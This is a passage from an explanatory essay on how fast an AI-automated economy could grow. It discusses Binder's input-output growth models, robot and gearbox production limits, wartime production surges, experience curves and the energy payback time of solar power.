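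Extraction costs would rise well before oil and gas ran out. If extraction took five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58, a far larger drop than metals cause. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, would end the reliance on oil, but Binder estimates that either would slow the economy even more. Binder also combines construction lags with doubled mining costs, which are meant to cover both poorer ores and more expensive energy. In that case, growth at emergency utilization is 0.59, and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years.

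### What past shortages can show

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resources will stop an industrial explosion, though they call for more research. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mines. Predictions that an essential resource would run out have often been wrong. They also cite the human body, made largely of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as proof that a capable "robot" does not need scarce materials.

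This record is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes today's mix of materials will stay fixed. Aluminium cables are one substitute already in use. But the human body shows only what is physically possible. Nobody knows how to manufacture anything like it, so it cannot help an economy that is copying today's factories.

The historical record also comes from an economy that took decades to double. Miners had more than a century to adapt as the grade of copper ore fell from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In Binder's estimates, the grade would halve again by the time the economy was five times as large, which would take about two and a half years at one doubling a year. AI could design substitutes and new extraction methods much faster than human engineers did, but it would still have to build the new mines, refineries and cable plants. We can't conclude from slower growth in the past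 that these would be ready in time.

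## From today's economy to one that copies itself

An economy that doubles every year has to make mainly machinery, metals and buildings, but most of what today's economy makes is something else. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most investment only replaces worn-out capital. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, reaching the fastest-growing mix would require machinery's share of US output to rise sixteenfold, and the share of primary metals such as steel and aluminium to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Businesses such as restaurants and clinics cannot make machine tools, so the economy would first have to build up the industries that can, and the first doubling would take longer than later ones.

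### A small automated sector that reinvests everything

Binder first works this out with a simple model. Investors set up a group of factories that robots run without people. This automated sector puts all its output into more factories and robots, so it grows at the maximum rate g. It also receives a fixed share s of GDP every year from the rest of the economy, which stays the same size. If Y is today's GDP, the sector's capital after t years is

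K = (s × Y/g) × (exp(g × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the whole economy does today. If each dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, the number of years this takes is

T = ln(1 + g × v/s)/g

Americans now invest about 13 per cent of GDP in buildings, equipment and housing. Binder finds that if all of that went to the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1 per cent of GDP, or roughly $30 billion a year, doubling would take about twelve years. (Setting g to 0.6 and v to 3 gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.) A contribution 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only seven or eight years because the sector can make up the difference by doubling seven more times.

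Binder treats 13 per cent as an upper limit. If builders put all of it into robot factories, nobody would replace old houses or power stations, and the rest of the economy would shrink. The model also treats a dollar's worth of housing and a dollar's worth of machine tools as interchangeable, which hides the problem of making the right goods.

### What the planner chooses

Binder's fuller model divides the US economy into 71 sectors, because finding the best path over time with all 398 would take too long. The coarser tables lower the maximum growth rate slightly, from 0.79 to 0.71 per year at emergency utilization.

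An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. She can leave a plant idle but cannot run it beyond its capacity. Current output must now cover what people consume as well as what industry needs. Binder fixes production methods, consumption and net exports at today's levels, so the planner can't speed up growth by letting living standards fall or by importing more machine tools.

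The planner also needs a goal, but according to the turnpike theorem, the choice of goal matters little if the deadline is far enough away. If she wants the most shoes possible in ten years, she does best to build machine tools, steel mills and power stations first, in the proportions that grow fastest, and to switch to shoe factories only near the end. A planner who wanted the most electricity would follow almost the same path. The theorem is named after toll roads, because on a long journey it is worth going out of your way to reach the fast road. With a deadline of two years, the first planner might do better to build shoe factories straight away.

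### How long the first doublings take

Industries grow at very different speeds in this model, so there is no single moment when the whole economy doubles. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Utilities grow the slowest among the industries that growth depends on, because energy production is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Every factory uses energy, so Binder takes utilities output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

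The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each level if new capital starts work at once.

| Assumption | 2× today's output | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same costs, emergency utilization | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The second doubling takes 1.4 to 1.9 years and the third 1.1 to 1.5, which is close to the pace of the fastest-growing mix. Paying for robots and computing barely delays the first doubling, but running plants around the clock brings it forward by almost two years.

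At emergency utilization, the number of robots rises from near zero to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 20 million robots cost $600 billion, about 1% of the value of the roughly $50 trillion in buildings and equipment the economy starts with.

Much of that $50 trillion is in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which a fast-growing economy would need less of. Binder tests whether the planner could save time by dismantling some of these buildings and reusing the parts. Even if she could recover an unrealistically large share of their value, she would save only a few months. Most of the buildings are in use, so she could not take them without lowering living standards, and a house is little help in making turbines. Asking people to postpone buying cars and other durable goods would also make a negligible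 difference, because durables are less than 2 per cent of consumption.

### How much output people would have to reinvest

So far consumption has stayed at today's level, which people would be unlikely to accept for long while output multiplied. Economists often model the choice between consuming now and growing faster with the Ramsey rule, which assumes that people choose their saving to get the most total wellbeing over time. In an economy with maximum growth rate g, the rule gives

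actual growth rate = (g − ρ)/η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may not live to enjoy it, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

With η at 1.5 and ρ at 0.1, growth falls from its maximum rate of 0.59 a year to 0.33, so the economy doubles in 2.1 years instead of 1.2. People then reinvest about 55 per cent of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives almost the same example, with growth of 0.32.

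The rule may not predict what people would actually do. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, and the most common answer in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1. If η is 1 and people discount the future only slightly, they should reinvest nearly everything, which no country does. Binder himself doubts that the rule describes saving in an economy changing so fast. Saving could rise in a military race, for example, or fall if people feared catastrophe.

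In a simpler example, Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers. Reinvesting half roughly halves the growth rate, so this figure implies a maximum rate of about 0.83 a year, which leaves little room for delays. His rate with construction lags and more expensive mining and energy is 0.59, and half of that would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

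The transition requires more saving than is usual in rich countries. If consumption stays fixed, the share of output invested passes 60 per cent in the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. If consumption starts to grow after a year, the share is around 40 to 50 per cent in the early years. Private investment in the United States is about 18 per cent of GDP, and even China, which has an exceptionally high saving rate, saves only a little over 40 per cent.

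Binder therefore limits how much the planner can invest and adds construction lags. The table shows how many years utilities take to double and, after the slash, to quadruple.

| Most that the planner can invest | No lag | Average lag of half a year | Average lag of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| 50 per cent of GDP | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
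| 30 per cent of GDP | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

Saving more than about 70 per cent does not help, because the makers of machinery and buildings cannot expand faster. Binder concludes that the first doubling would take roughly four to five years on the most plausible assumptions. The second doubling would take 2.3 years in the middle case, which assumes a limit of 50 per cent and a lag of half a year.

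Four to five years for the first doubling looks optimistic for two reasons. First, Americans now save closer to 20 per cent than 30, and at 20 per cent the first doubling takes almost six years even without a lag. Second, every figure in this table assumes emergency utilization from the first day, when there are hardly any robots to work the night shifts. If plants ran as they do now, the first doubling would take 4.3 years without lags. A half-year lag adds 1.7 years in the table's top row. If it added as much here, the total would be about six years.

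One restriction in the model works the other way, at least for a single country. A country that could import machine tools, or that already made more of them than the United States does, would start closer to the fastest-growing mix. The world as a whole cannot import machine tools.

### Whether factories could make robots this fast

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from the parts that robots need. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand practically unlimited, and ask how many humanoids factories could be making per year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 15 million plausible. In this scenario, human managers and workers run everything, and robots do not yet help to build robots.

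The tightest constraint is precision gearboxes, which slow a motor down and increase its turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise gearbox output 10- to 30-fold, which gives their range of 5 to 15 million robots. Hands with many small joints could triple the number of gearboxes each robot needs. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* points to the same weakness in actuators, which are the largest part of a humanoid's cost but have one of the least developed supplier bases.

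Factory space and staff matter less. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers in total. Builders in China could finish such plants in six to nine months, while Western builders usually need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

Binder uses this study to check his robot numbers, but he counts robots in existence, while Denain and Rivière count robots made per year. If production reaches 10 million a year after three years and 20 million after four, factories make about 14 million robots in the fourth year. Adding the several million made earlier brings the total close to Binder's 20 million. If production reached only 3 million a year after three years and doubled in the fourth, the total would be nearer 6 million. Binder's numbers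 are therefore possible, but only if production falls in the more optimistic part of the range. The check also covers only robots, which are easier to multiply than power stations.

Benjamin Todd's 2025 estimate, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far higher. The world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, the factories could make almost a billion robots a year, and Todd thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and warns that a particular part might run short.

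Gearboxes could well be that part. At six per robot, making a billion robots a year would take 6 billion gearboxes a year, 2,000 times today's output. The weight of steel a car plant uses is therefore a poor measure of how many robots it could make. One of Todd's readers objected that final assembly is rarely the bottleneck. A car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, and this reader thought that robots with many precise joints would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. Todd's own calculation is also much slower without converted factories. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, it takes 17 years to reach a billion a year.

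Todd expects superintelligent AI to help make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year about a year after superintelligence arrived. Todd replied that profit margins of 90 to 99 per cent would be a huge incentive, but that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the Second World War. For Kokotajlo's guess to be right, gearbox makers and all their suppliers would have to expand about 2,000-fold within that year, or robot makers would have to switch to designs without such gearboxes.

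### What earlier surges in production show

Sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which Davidson and Hadshar use as a comparison, grew more slowly, doubling every two years. All three were new products with small initial sales, and the rest of the economy could easily supply what their makers needed. If humanoid production also doubled every two years, it would take almost 19 years to grow from about 16,000 robots in 2025 to 10 million a year.

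Reaching 10 million by 2030 would require much faster growth. Denain and Rivière project about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, so production would have to double about every six months for the next three years. Humanoid output has recently doubled that fast, but from a tiny base, and mostly because buyers wanted robots for research or marketing.

Output has sometimes grown this fast in wartime. The table shows Denain and Rivière's figures for the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand jumped, along with the doubling time implied by the later figure.

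| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |
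| Small video-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

Synthetic rubber, the fastest case, took four years to grow from almost nothing into a large industry, even with enormous government spending. American tank output was already growing rapidly before the war effort, and rapid growth is easier when few factories make tanks. Second World War production also fell sharply as soon as governments stopped ordering.

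American car makers supplied much of this growth by switching their plants to military vehicles. This is consistent with Binder's finding that repurposing existing capital saves only a few months, because a converted car plant still needs steel and electricity, and converting it does not produce more of either. An automated economy would also have no car plants to spare, since motor vehicles rise from 1.8 to 6.2 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The wartime surges are good evidence that output of one kind of machine can double in well under a year, as machinery does in his model. But each industry expanded by taking workers and materials from the others, so the surges are poor evidence about the whole economy.

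### What changes without a perfect planner

No real economy has a planner who knows the best path and can direct every industry along it from the first day, but Binder expects competition to achieve much of what such a planner would. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would start up again. More people might work in factories during the boom.

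Prices may not be enough, however. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI shifts income to owners of capital, who save more of it. Their saving lowers interest rates, which allows the economy to sustain a much larger stock of capital. But the economy never reaches that larger stock if investors price firms rationally while capital is still scarce. Investors need to value AI firms above the rational price for a time, and the extra capital can remain after their optimism fades.

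Caballero's high-capital economy settles at a steady level instead of doubling every year, so his result does not apply directly. People would also buy a robot that pays for itself in six weeks even if they were not optimistic. But a turbine maker would have to expand many times over, building plants that take years to earn back their cost, and would do so only if it expected the boom to last. Its managers might worry that the plants would end up idle, as wartime factories did when orders stopped.

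GATE, a model from Epoch AI, also has a single representative agent make all the saving and investment decisions. Its default scenario projects world economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Two economists who discussed the model in the podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* were sceptical, and said the figure had them practically falling out of their chairs.

The assumption of full automation from the first day is even less realistic. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but had not spread everywhere six years later. The speaker blames some mix of low margins, the need for human maintenance, and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the company will need years to build enough of them to replace most taxis.

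Binder answers that a few missing skills would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This works only if people can learn that task and live where the work is. If the task is repairing robots, for example, the economy first needs millions of trained technicians. But firms would probably build many robots and machine tools before automation was complete, which would shorten the transition afterward.

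The simple model of an automated sector gives a rough idea of how much these problems could matter. With g at 0.6 and 13 per cent of GDP going to the sector, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If bad planning wastes nine-tenths of that investment, the doubling takes about 8 years. If robots break down so often that g is only 0.3, it takes about 7 years. With both problems, it takes about 14 years.

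## How growth could speed up as production expands

The automated economy described so far has a fixed maximum growth rate. Once it has the right mix of industries, it doubles about once a year, and the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. Output per person in industrialised countries has also long grown at a fairly stable pace, though a far slower one. Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe this pattern in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and note that AI might end it.

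If the growth rate rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Switching to better production methods could raise the rate once, while learning could keep raising it, because every expansion of output would make the next machines cheaper. Binder expects both, and he thinks AI-built technology would transform production within a few doublings. In the third part of his series, he works out how much an economy could gain from methods that exist today or existed in the past.

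### Building only what machines need

A mine that employs people also needs offices, a car park, lunches and a payroll department. Binder goes through the input-output tables and removes whatever exists only for workers. He cuts offices entirely and takes 10 per cent off factories and vehicles to exclude things like locker rooms and drivers' cabs. Offices, rented or owned, account for the largest savings. Legal and accounting services are harder to classify, because an automated firm has no employment disputes but still needs audits, and he calls his figure for them crude.

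According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), these cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 per year if new capital starts work at once. With his shortest construction lags, the rate rises only from 0.68 to 0.88, because delays reduce growth more in a faster economy. He is more confident in this change than in any other, with good reason, because a factory without office workers needs no new inventions to do without offices.

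Better management would add less. Binder assumes AI could close a third of the gap between average and top plants, which would make the average manufacturing plant roughly 12 per cent more productive. He attributes half of that gain to saving labour, which would hardly matter because robots would already have made labour so cheap. The remaining gain, about 6 per cent, would come from using machinery and materials more efficiently. The even split is a guess, since no study has measured it directly.

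### Equipment that wears out sooner

Durable machines become a worse purchase as growth speeds up. Suppose one press costs $100,000 and lasts 20 years, while a flimsier one costs $80,000 and lasts 8. The yearly cost of each is its price spread over its lifespan, plus the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At today's real interest rate of about 5 per cent, the durable press costs $10,000 a year and the flimsy one $14,000. In an economy growing at 0.7 per year, money tied up in a press has to earn about 70 per cent a year, so the durable press costs $75,000 a year and the flimsy one $66,000.

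Binder gives the example of a machine that lasts 30 years in an economy that doubles every year. By the time it wears out, the economy is about a billion times as large, so the machine's later decades of service are worth almost nothing.

For the same reason, *Part 4* uses a design life of one year instead of 25 for solar panels. Other equipment can't be redesigned as much, because a foundation has to carry its load and a cable its current, however soon they will be replaced. Binder sets a separate limit for each kind of capital and finds that redesign up to those limits would raise growth from 0.68 to almost 0.85 per year. About half of the gain would come from buildings.

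The limits are weak evidence because the AI model Claude estimated them from the main components of each good, without measurements. Binder expects the total to be more reliable than the individual figures, but it would not be if Claude's estimates were consistently too optimistic. He thinks a uniform saving of 10 per cent is probably conservative, but is unsure whether engineers could achieve the larger savings.

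### More robots and less machinery

Firms today buy a lot of machinery to avoid paying wages. Suppose a loading system costs $500,000, lasts 20 years and replaces two workers who earn $70,000 a year each. At 5 per cent interest, it costs $50,000 a year and saves $140,000. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage. The two jobs would then cost about $11,000 a year, so the loading system would no longer be worth buying.

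When every industry in his model makes this choice, half of them cut their other machinery per unit of output by more than half, and half of them more than double their robots and computers. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because the model relies on studies of how plants responded to small changes in wages, while the price of labour in the model falls by 92 per cent. Even if a plant can replace one forklift with two labourers, a refinery may not be able to do without half its pipes.

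### Why a 1947 steel mill might be worth reviving

There is more direct historical evidence that production can use less machinery. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more equipment per tonne. High wages gave firms a good reason to abandon the older design, but it would be the better one to copy if cheap robots could fill the fifty jobs. Binder also finds that the maximum rate at which the United States as a whole could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because industry has kept adding machinery to save workers.

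To see how much older methods could help, he combines the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treats each year's economy as an island with its own methods, except that all of them get robots and computers from the 2017 island. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to do its own construction. An aluminium smelter that uses 1972 methods must also use 1972 construction and legal services. A computer program then finds the combination that grows fastest.

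Only 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables are similar enough to their counterparts in older tables to compare. Binder compares physical quantities, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours, for the best-matched goods, but has to use inflation-adjusted sales for the least certain group. The program mostly takes heavy materials from the oldest tables and machinery from the 1987 tables.

The next table gives his results with plants at emergency utilization, the cost of robots and computing, and his shortest construction lags.

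| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without provision for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more robot labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 7 months |
| Without provision for people, plus the best-matched older methods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| All comparable older methods, without provision for people, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

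Binder's central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He does not think existing or historical methods could push the rate much higher. Only the last row comes near the top of that range, and it depends on the comparisons he trusts least.

That row is probably too high, because the lowest of several uncertain capital estimates is likely to be an underestimate. Suppose five tables describe mills that need the same capital, and each figure has a random error of about 20 per cent. The lowest figure will on average be about 23 per cent too low. The oldest data are also rough, because Binder had no breakdown of capital by type for 1947 and used the 1963 proportions instead. Some of the equipment that mills have added since then limits pollution, so going back to the older methods would increase it.

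A rate of about 1 per year is therefore easier to defend than 2. Both figures assume that people reinvest everything. If they reinvested half, production would double every 17 months at the lower rate and every 8 months at the higher one. Binder has not recalculated the cost of poorer ores for these methods, but he doubts that it would change the overall conclusion.

### How practice lowers costs

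Changes such as closing a firm's offices can each be made only once, so they would not make growth accelerate indefinitely. Learning could have a continuing effect. An experience curve shows how far a product's cost falls each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If three doublings halve the cost, each doubling cuts it by about 21 per cent. A robot that cost $100,000 after factories had made 100,000 of them would then cost $50,000 after they had made 800,000.

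Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. The last column of the table below separates measures that their note combines.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | What has to double |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | Cumulative production |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | Cumulative production |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | Cumulative production |
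| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | Cumulative production |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research effort |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | Research effort |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | Research effort |
| Robots | 1 | Production, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data |

The production figures come from a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and co-authors, who compared costs with output for dozens of technologies. The research figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and co-authors, who asked how much more research it takes to keep productivity rising.

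This difference matters most for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The figure of 0.2 means that each doubling in density went with 15 per cent more research effort, not that chip makers could halve their costs by producing 15 per cent more chips. Bloom and Jones's team found that research effort on chips had grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s, or just over four doublings, while density had doubled about 20 times.

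Davidson and Hadshar connect the two measures by assuming that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. They argue that twice as many robots would provide twice as many opportunities to collect data and run experiments. This is plausible, but somebody still has to pay for the research, and a company could spend that money on more robots instead.

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. This range excludes the slower half of the figures for chemicals, energy and agriculture, which an industrial network needs as much as it needs robots.

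### How a rising growth rate runs to infinity

Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. If this takes k doublings of output, the growth rate is

g = g₀ × (K/K₀)^(1/k)

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate, and K/K₀ is how many times larger the economy has become. If k is 3, the economy grows twice as fast as it did at first once it has expanded eightfold, and four times as fast once it has expanded 64-fold.

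If growth starts at one doubling a year (g₀ = 0.693), the first three doublings take 2.2 years rather than three, because growth speeds up along the way. The next three take 1.1 years, and the three after that take about half a year. Because the times keep halving, they add up to a finite total even though the number of doublings is unlimited. The formula reaches infinity after k/g₀ years, which is 4.3 years here.

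No real economy can do that, since it would need infinite energy and materials. Its growth would stop following the formula well before then, partly because construction lags limit how much the growth rate can rise as machines become more productive.

Learning would also have to reach nearly every industry. Suppose half of the capital an economy needs keeps getting cheaper and the other half doesn't. When the cost of the first half falls by 50 per cent, the total cost falls by only a quarter, so growth rises by a third. Even if that half became free, growth could only double. Cheaper humanoids alone would raise growth even less, because making robots takes only 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

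### How short doubling times could get before energy runs out

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves to estimate how fast robots might be multiplying when their numbers reach the maximum the Earth could support. They expect energy to set that limit. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet, and 5 per cent of that is 10¹⁶ watts. If each robot ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, this would power 10¹⁴ robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive.

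Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so the number could rise by nine factors of ten. With k at 3, the doubling time would fall by three factors of ten, from a year to about nine hours. It would fall to about six days with k at 5, and to less than a second with k at 1. They conclude only that doubling times of days or weeks are possible, which fits their comparisons with living things.

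A doubling time of under a second can't be right, because no factory could move its parts into place that fast. The main problem is the starting point, since humanoids are new and rare, while the furnaces, chemical plants and power stations that would have to multiply with them already exist on a very large scale. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other types of capital with less favourable experience curves could hold growth back.

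World energy use is a better starting point because it reflects the whole industrial system. *Part 4* puts it at 18 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. Reaching 10¹⁶ watts from there would require about 560-fold growth, or 2.7 factors of ten instead of nine. The next table applies the formula to that growth, starting from a doubling time of one year. The table is a recalculation, not a result from Davidson and Hadshar or Binder.

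| Doublings of output that halve costs (k) | Formula reaches infinity after | Time to grow 560-fold | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 16 hours |
| 3 | 4.3 years | 3.8 years | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 7.2 years | 5.2 years | 15 weeks |
| 10 | 14.4 years | 6.8 years | 6 months |
| No learning | Never | 9.1 years | 1 year |

With k at 3, the doubling time falls to about six weeks, and learning lets the economy reach the energy limit in less than four years instead of nine. Doubling in under a day would require costs across all of industry to halve with every doubling of output.

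The limit may be too high. *Part 4* uses 6,000 terawatts as the scale of solar power that covers all land, which is less than the 10,000 terawatts assumed here. At 6,000 terawatts, the doubling time would be seven and a half weeks.

Using energy more efficiently would allow more growth, but probably not much more for basic materials. According to *Part 4*, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. If all production halved the energy it uses per unit of output, output could grow about 1,100-fold, and the doubling time would fall to five weeks.

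Starting with better methods would matter more. If the economy initially doubled every four to eight months, as Binder estimates, the same learning would shorten the doubling time to between two and four weeks. But this calculation counts some improvements twice, because redesigning equipment to use less material is one way experience lowers costs.

Construction lags, however, slow growth. Suppose machines were productive enough to double the economy in six weeks if they started work at once, but materials still waited an average of three months before a new plant opened. The economy would double only about every three months. For growth to keep speeding up, construction would have to get faster too.

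### Whether learning comes from output, time or research

The table also assumes that learning depends on how much industry produces. Costs have usually fallen as output has grown, but that does not prove that the growth in output lowered them. Nagy's team found that a curve based on cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than one that assumed a steady fall each year. Output of most technologies has grown at a fairly constant rate, so the two curves are hard to tell apart.

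An industrial explosion would be much faster if rising output itself causes costs to fall than if costs fall for other reasons. Take an industry whose cumulative output has doubled every five years and whose costs have halved every 15. If output drives the savings, costs halve with every three doublings of output (k = 3), and the economy grows 560-fold in 3.8 years, by which time it is doubling every six weeks. If costs would have halved every 15 years anyway, because science and other industries were advancing, the same growth takes 7.6 years, and the economy is doubling about every eight months by the end.

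Even if output is what matters, mature industries would learn slowly at first. The total number of humanoids ever made can double within months because it is so small. But an industry that has already produced 40 times its present yearly output would need almost five years to double its cumulative production if it doubled its output every year, with some acceleration from learning. By then it would be producing more than 30 times as much per year. If the whole economy were like this, the doubling time at the energy limit would be about five months, even with k at 3.

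Abundant AI research could speed up learning without waiting for production to grow. AI systems could simulate thousands of gearbox designs and have robots build only the best few. They could also compare records from every factory, so that a fault found in one plant could be corrected in all the others. An economy that doubles every year would adopt better designs quickly, because at least half of its machines would be less than a year old.

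However, adding researchers does not always speed up progress proportionately. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of the economics of AI criticises a widely used growth model, named after Charles Jones, for placing no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. In that model, a sudden, very large increase in researchers produces very fast progress, even with diminishing returns. The speaker thinks this cannot be right and gives the example of adding more and more engineers to speed up an assembly line.

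For example, a thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand furnace linings, and a thousand furnaces can test them all at once. But if the test is whether a lining survives six months of heat, it still takes six months. Shorter-lived equipment would help, because a part designed to last one year doesn't need a twenty-year endurance test. Some problems also remain unsolved after long research. As *Part 4* notes, producers still make titanium by the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

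AI research would probably bring the largest gains where engineers can test a design by simulation or in a few hours, as they can with robot controls and many machined parts. It would bring smaller gains in basic materials and in equipment that takes months to test. Very fast growth would make it harder to use lessons that take months to learn. If a plant took six months to build and output doubled every six weeks, then by the time the first plant opened and engineers could see its faults, builders would be starting about 20 times as many plants as when they began it.

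## The limit set by energy

Furnaces, robots and data centres all run on energy, and building an energy system takes energy too. The energy payback time is how long such a system must run to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time is ten days.

Energy payback time limits how fast the stock of panels can grow. With a payback time of ten days, even if all the energy from the panels went into making more panels, the stock could grow by at most a tenth per day, doubling in about seven days (0.693 × 10). With a payback time of one year, doubling takes at least eight months. Actual growth would be slower because other industries also use energy. An economy can grow faster than its energy supply only while it keeps reducing the energy it uses per unit of output.

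### What happens when solar panels replace fossil fuels

In *Part 4*, Binder considers an automated economy running at emergency utilization, without offices and other provision for people. He found that it can grow at up to 1.15 per year when it burns fossil fuels, doubling in about seven months. If the whole economy instead runs on electricity from today's large solar farms, the maximum rate falls to 0.48 per year, and doubling takes 17 months.

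The next table shows why. For each industry, it gives how many days the plant must run to make as much of the industry's product as it takes to build the plant, including what suppliers use.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy | Payback when electrified with solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
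| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

A gas power station is small for the energy it delivers because its fuel is concentrated. Sunlight is spread thinly, so a solar farm needs a lot of glass, metal and silicon to collect it. The solar farm's payback time of 572 days, or 1.6 years, would by itself limit growth to 0.64 per year, and the needs of other industries reduce this to 0.48.

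No industry dominates the fossil-fuelled economy in this way. The longest payback time of any of its industries is 41 days, which by itself would allow growth of 9 per year, far above the actual maximum. Binder finds that even if energy were free, the rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

### How Binder's figure compares with published studies

Binder derives the 1.6 years from money flows, but engineers have also measured energy payback time directly. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for silicon panels on European roofs and 0.9 years for one thin-film type. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the current figure at about one year. According to pv magazine (2021), the payback time for the same Chinese-made module would be 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

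These times look shorter than Binder's partly because the studies credit solar panels with the fuel that a power station would otherwise have burned. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025) assumes that the grid turns 35 per cent of a fuel's energy into electricity, so each unit of solar electricity counts as almost three units of fuel. An all-solar economy has no such fuel to save. A published payback of one year would still be one year there if the panel factories used only electricity, but it would rise to 2.9 years if they used only heat and electricity had to replace it unit for unit. Binder's 1.6 years is within that range. The rooftop studies also leave out batteries and long-distance transmission lines, which a solar economy would need.

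Energy payback time has fallen more slowly than price. Philipps and Warmuth report that each doubling of cumulative production has cut payback time by 12.8 per cent and module prices by 25.7 per cent, so payback time takes about five doublings to halve and price just over two. At that pace, cutting payback time from one year to ten days would take about 26 more doublings. Only about 15 would be enough to cover all the land on Earth with panels, so a ten-day payback would require a different kind of panel.

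### The least energy that materials can take

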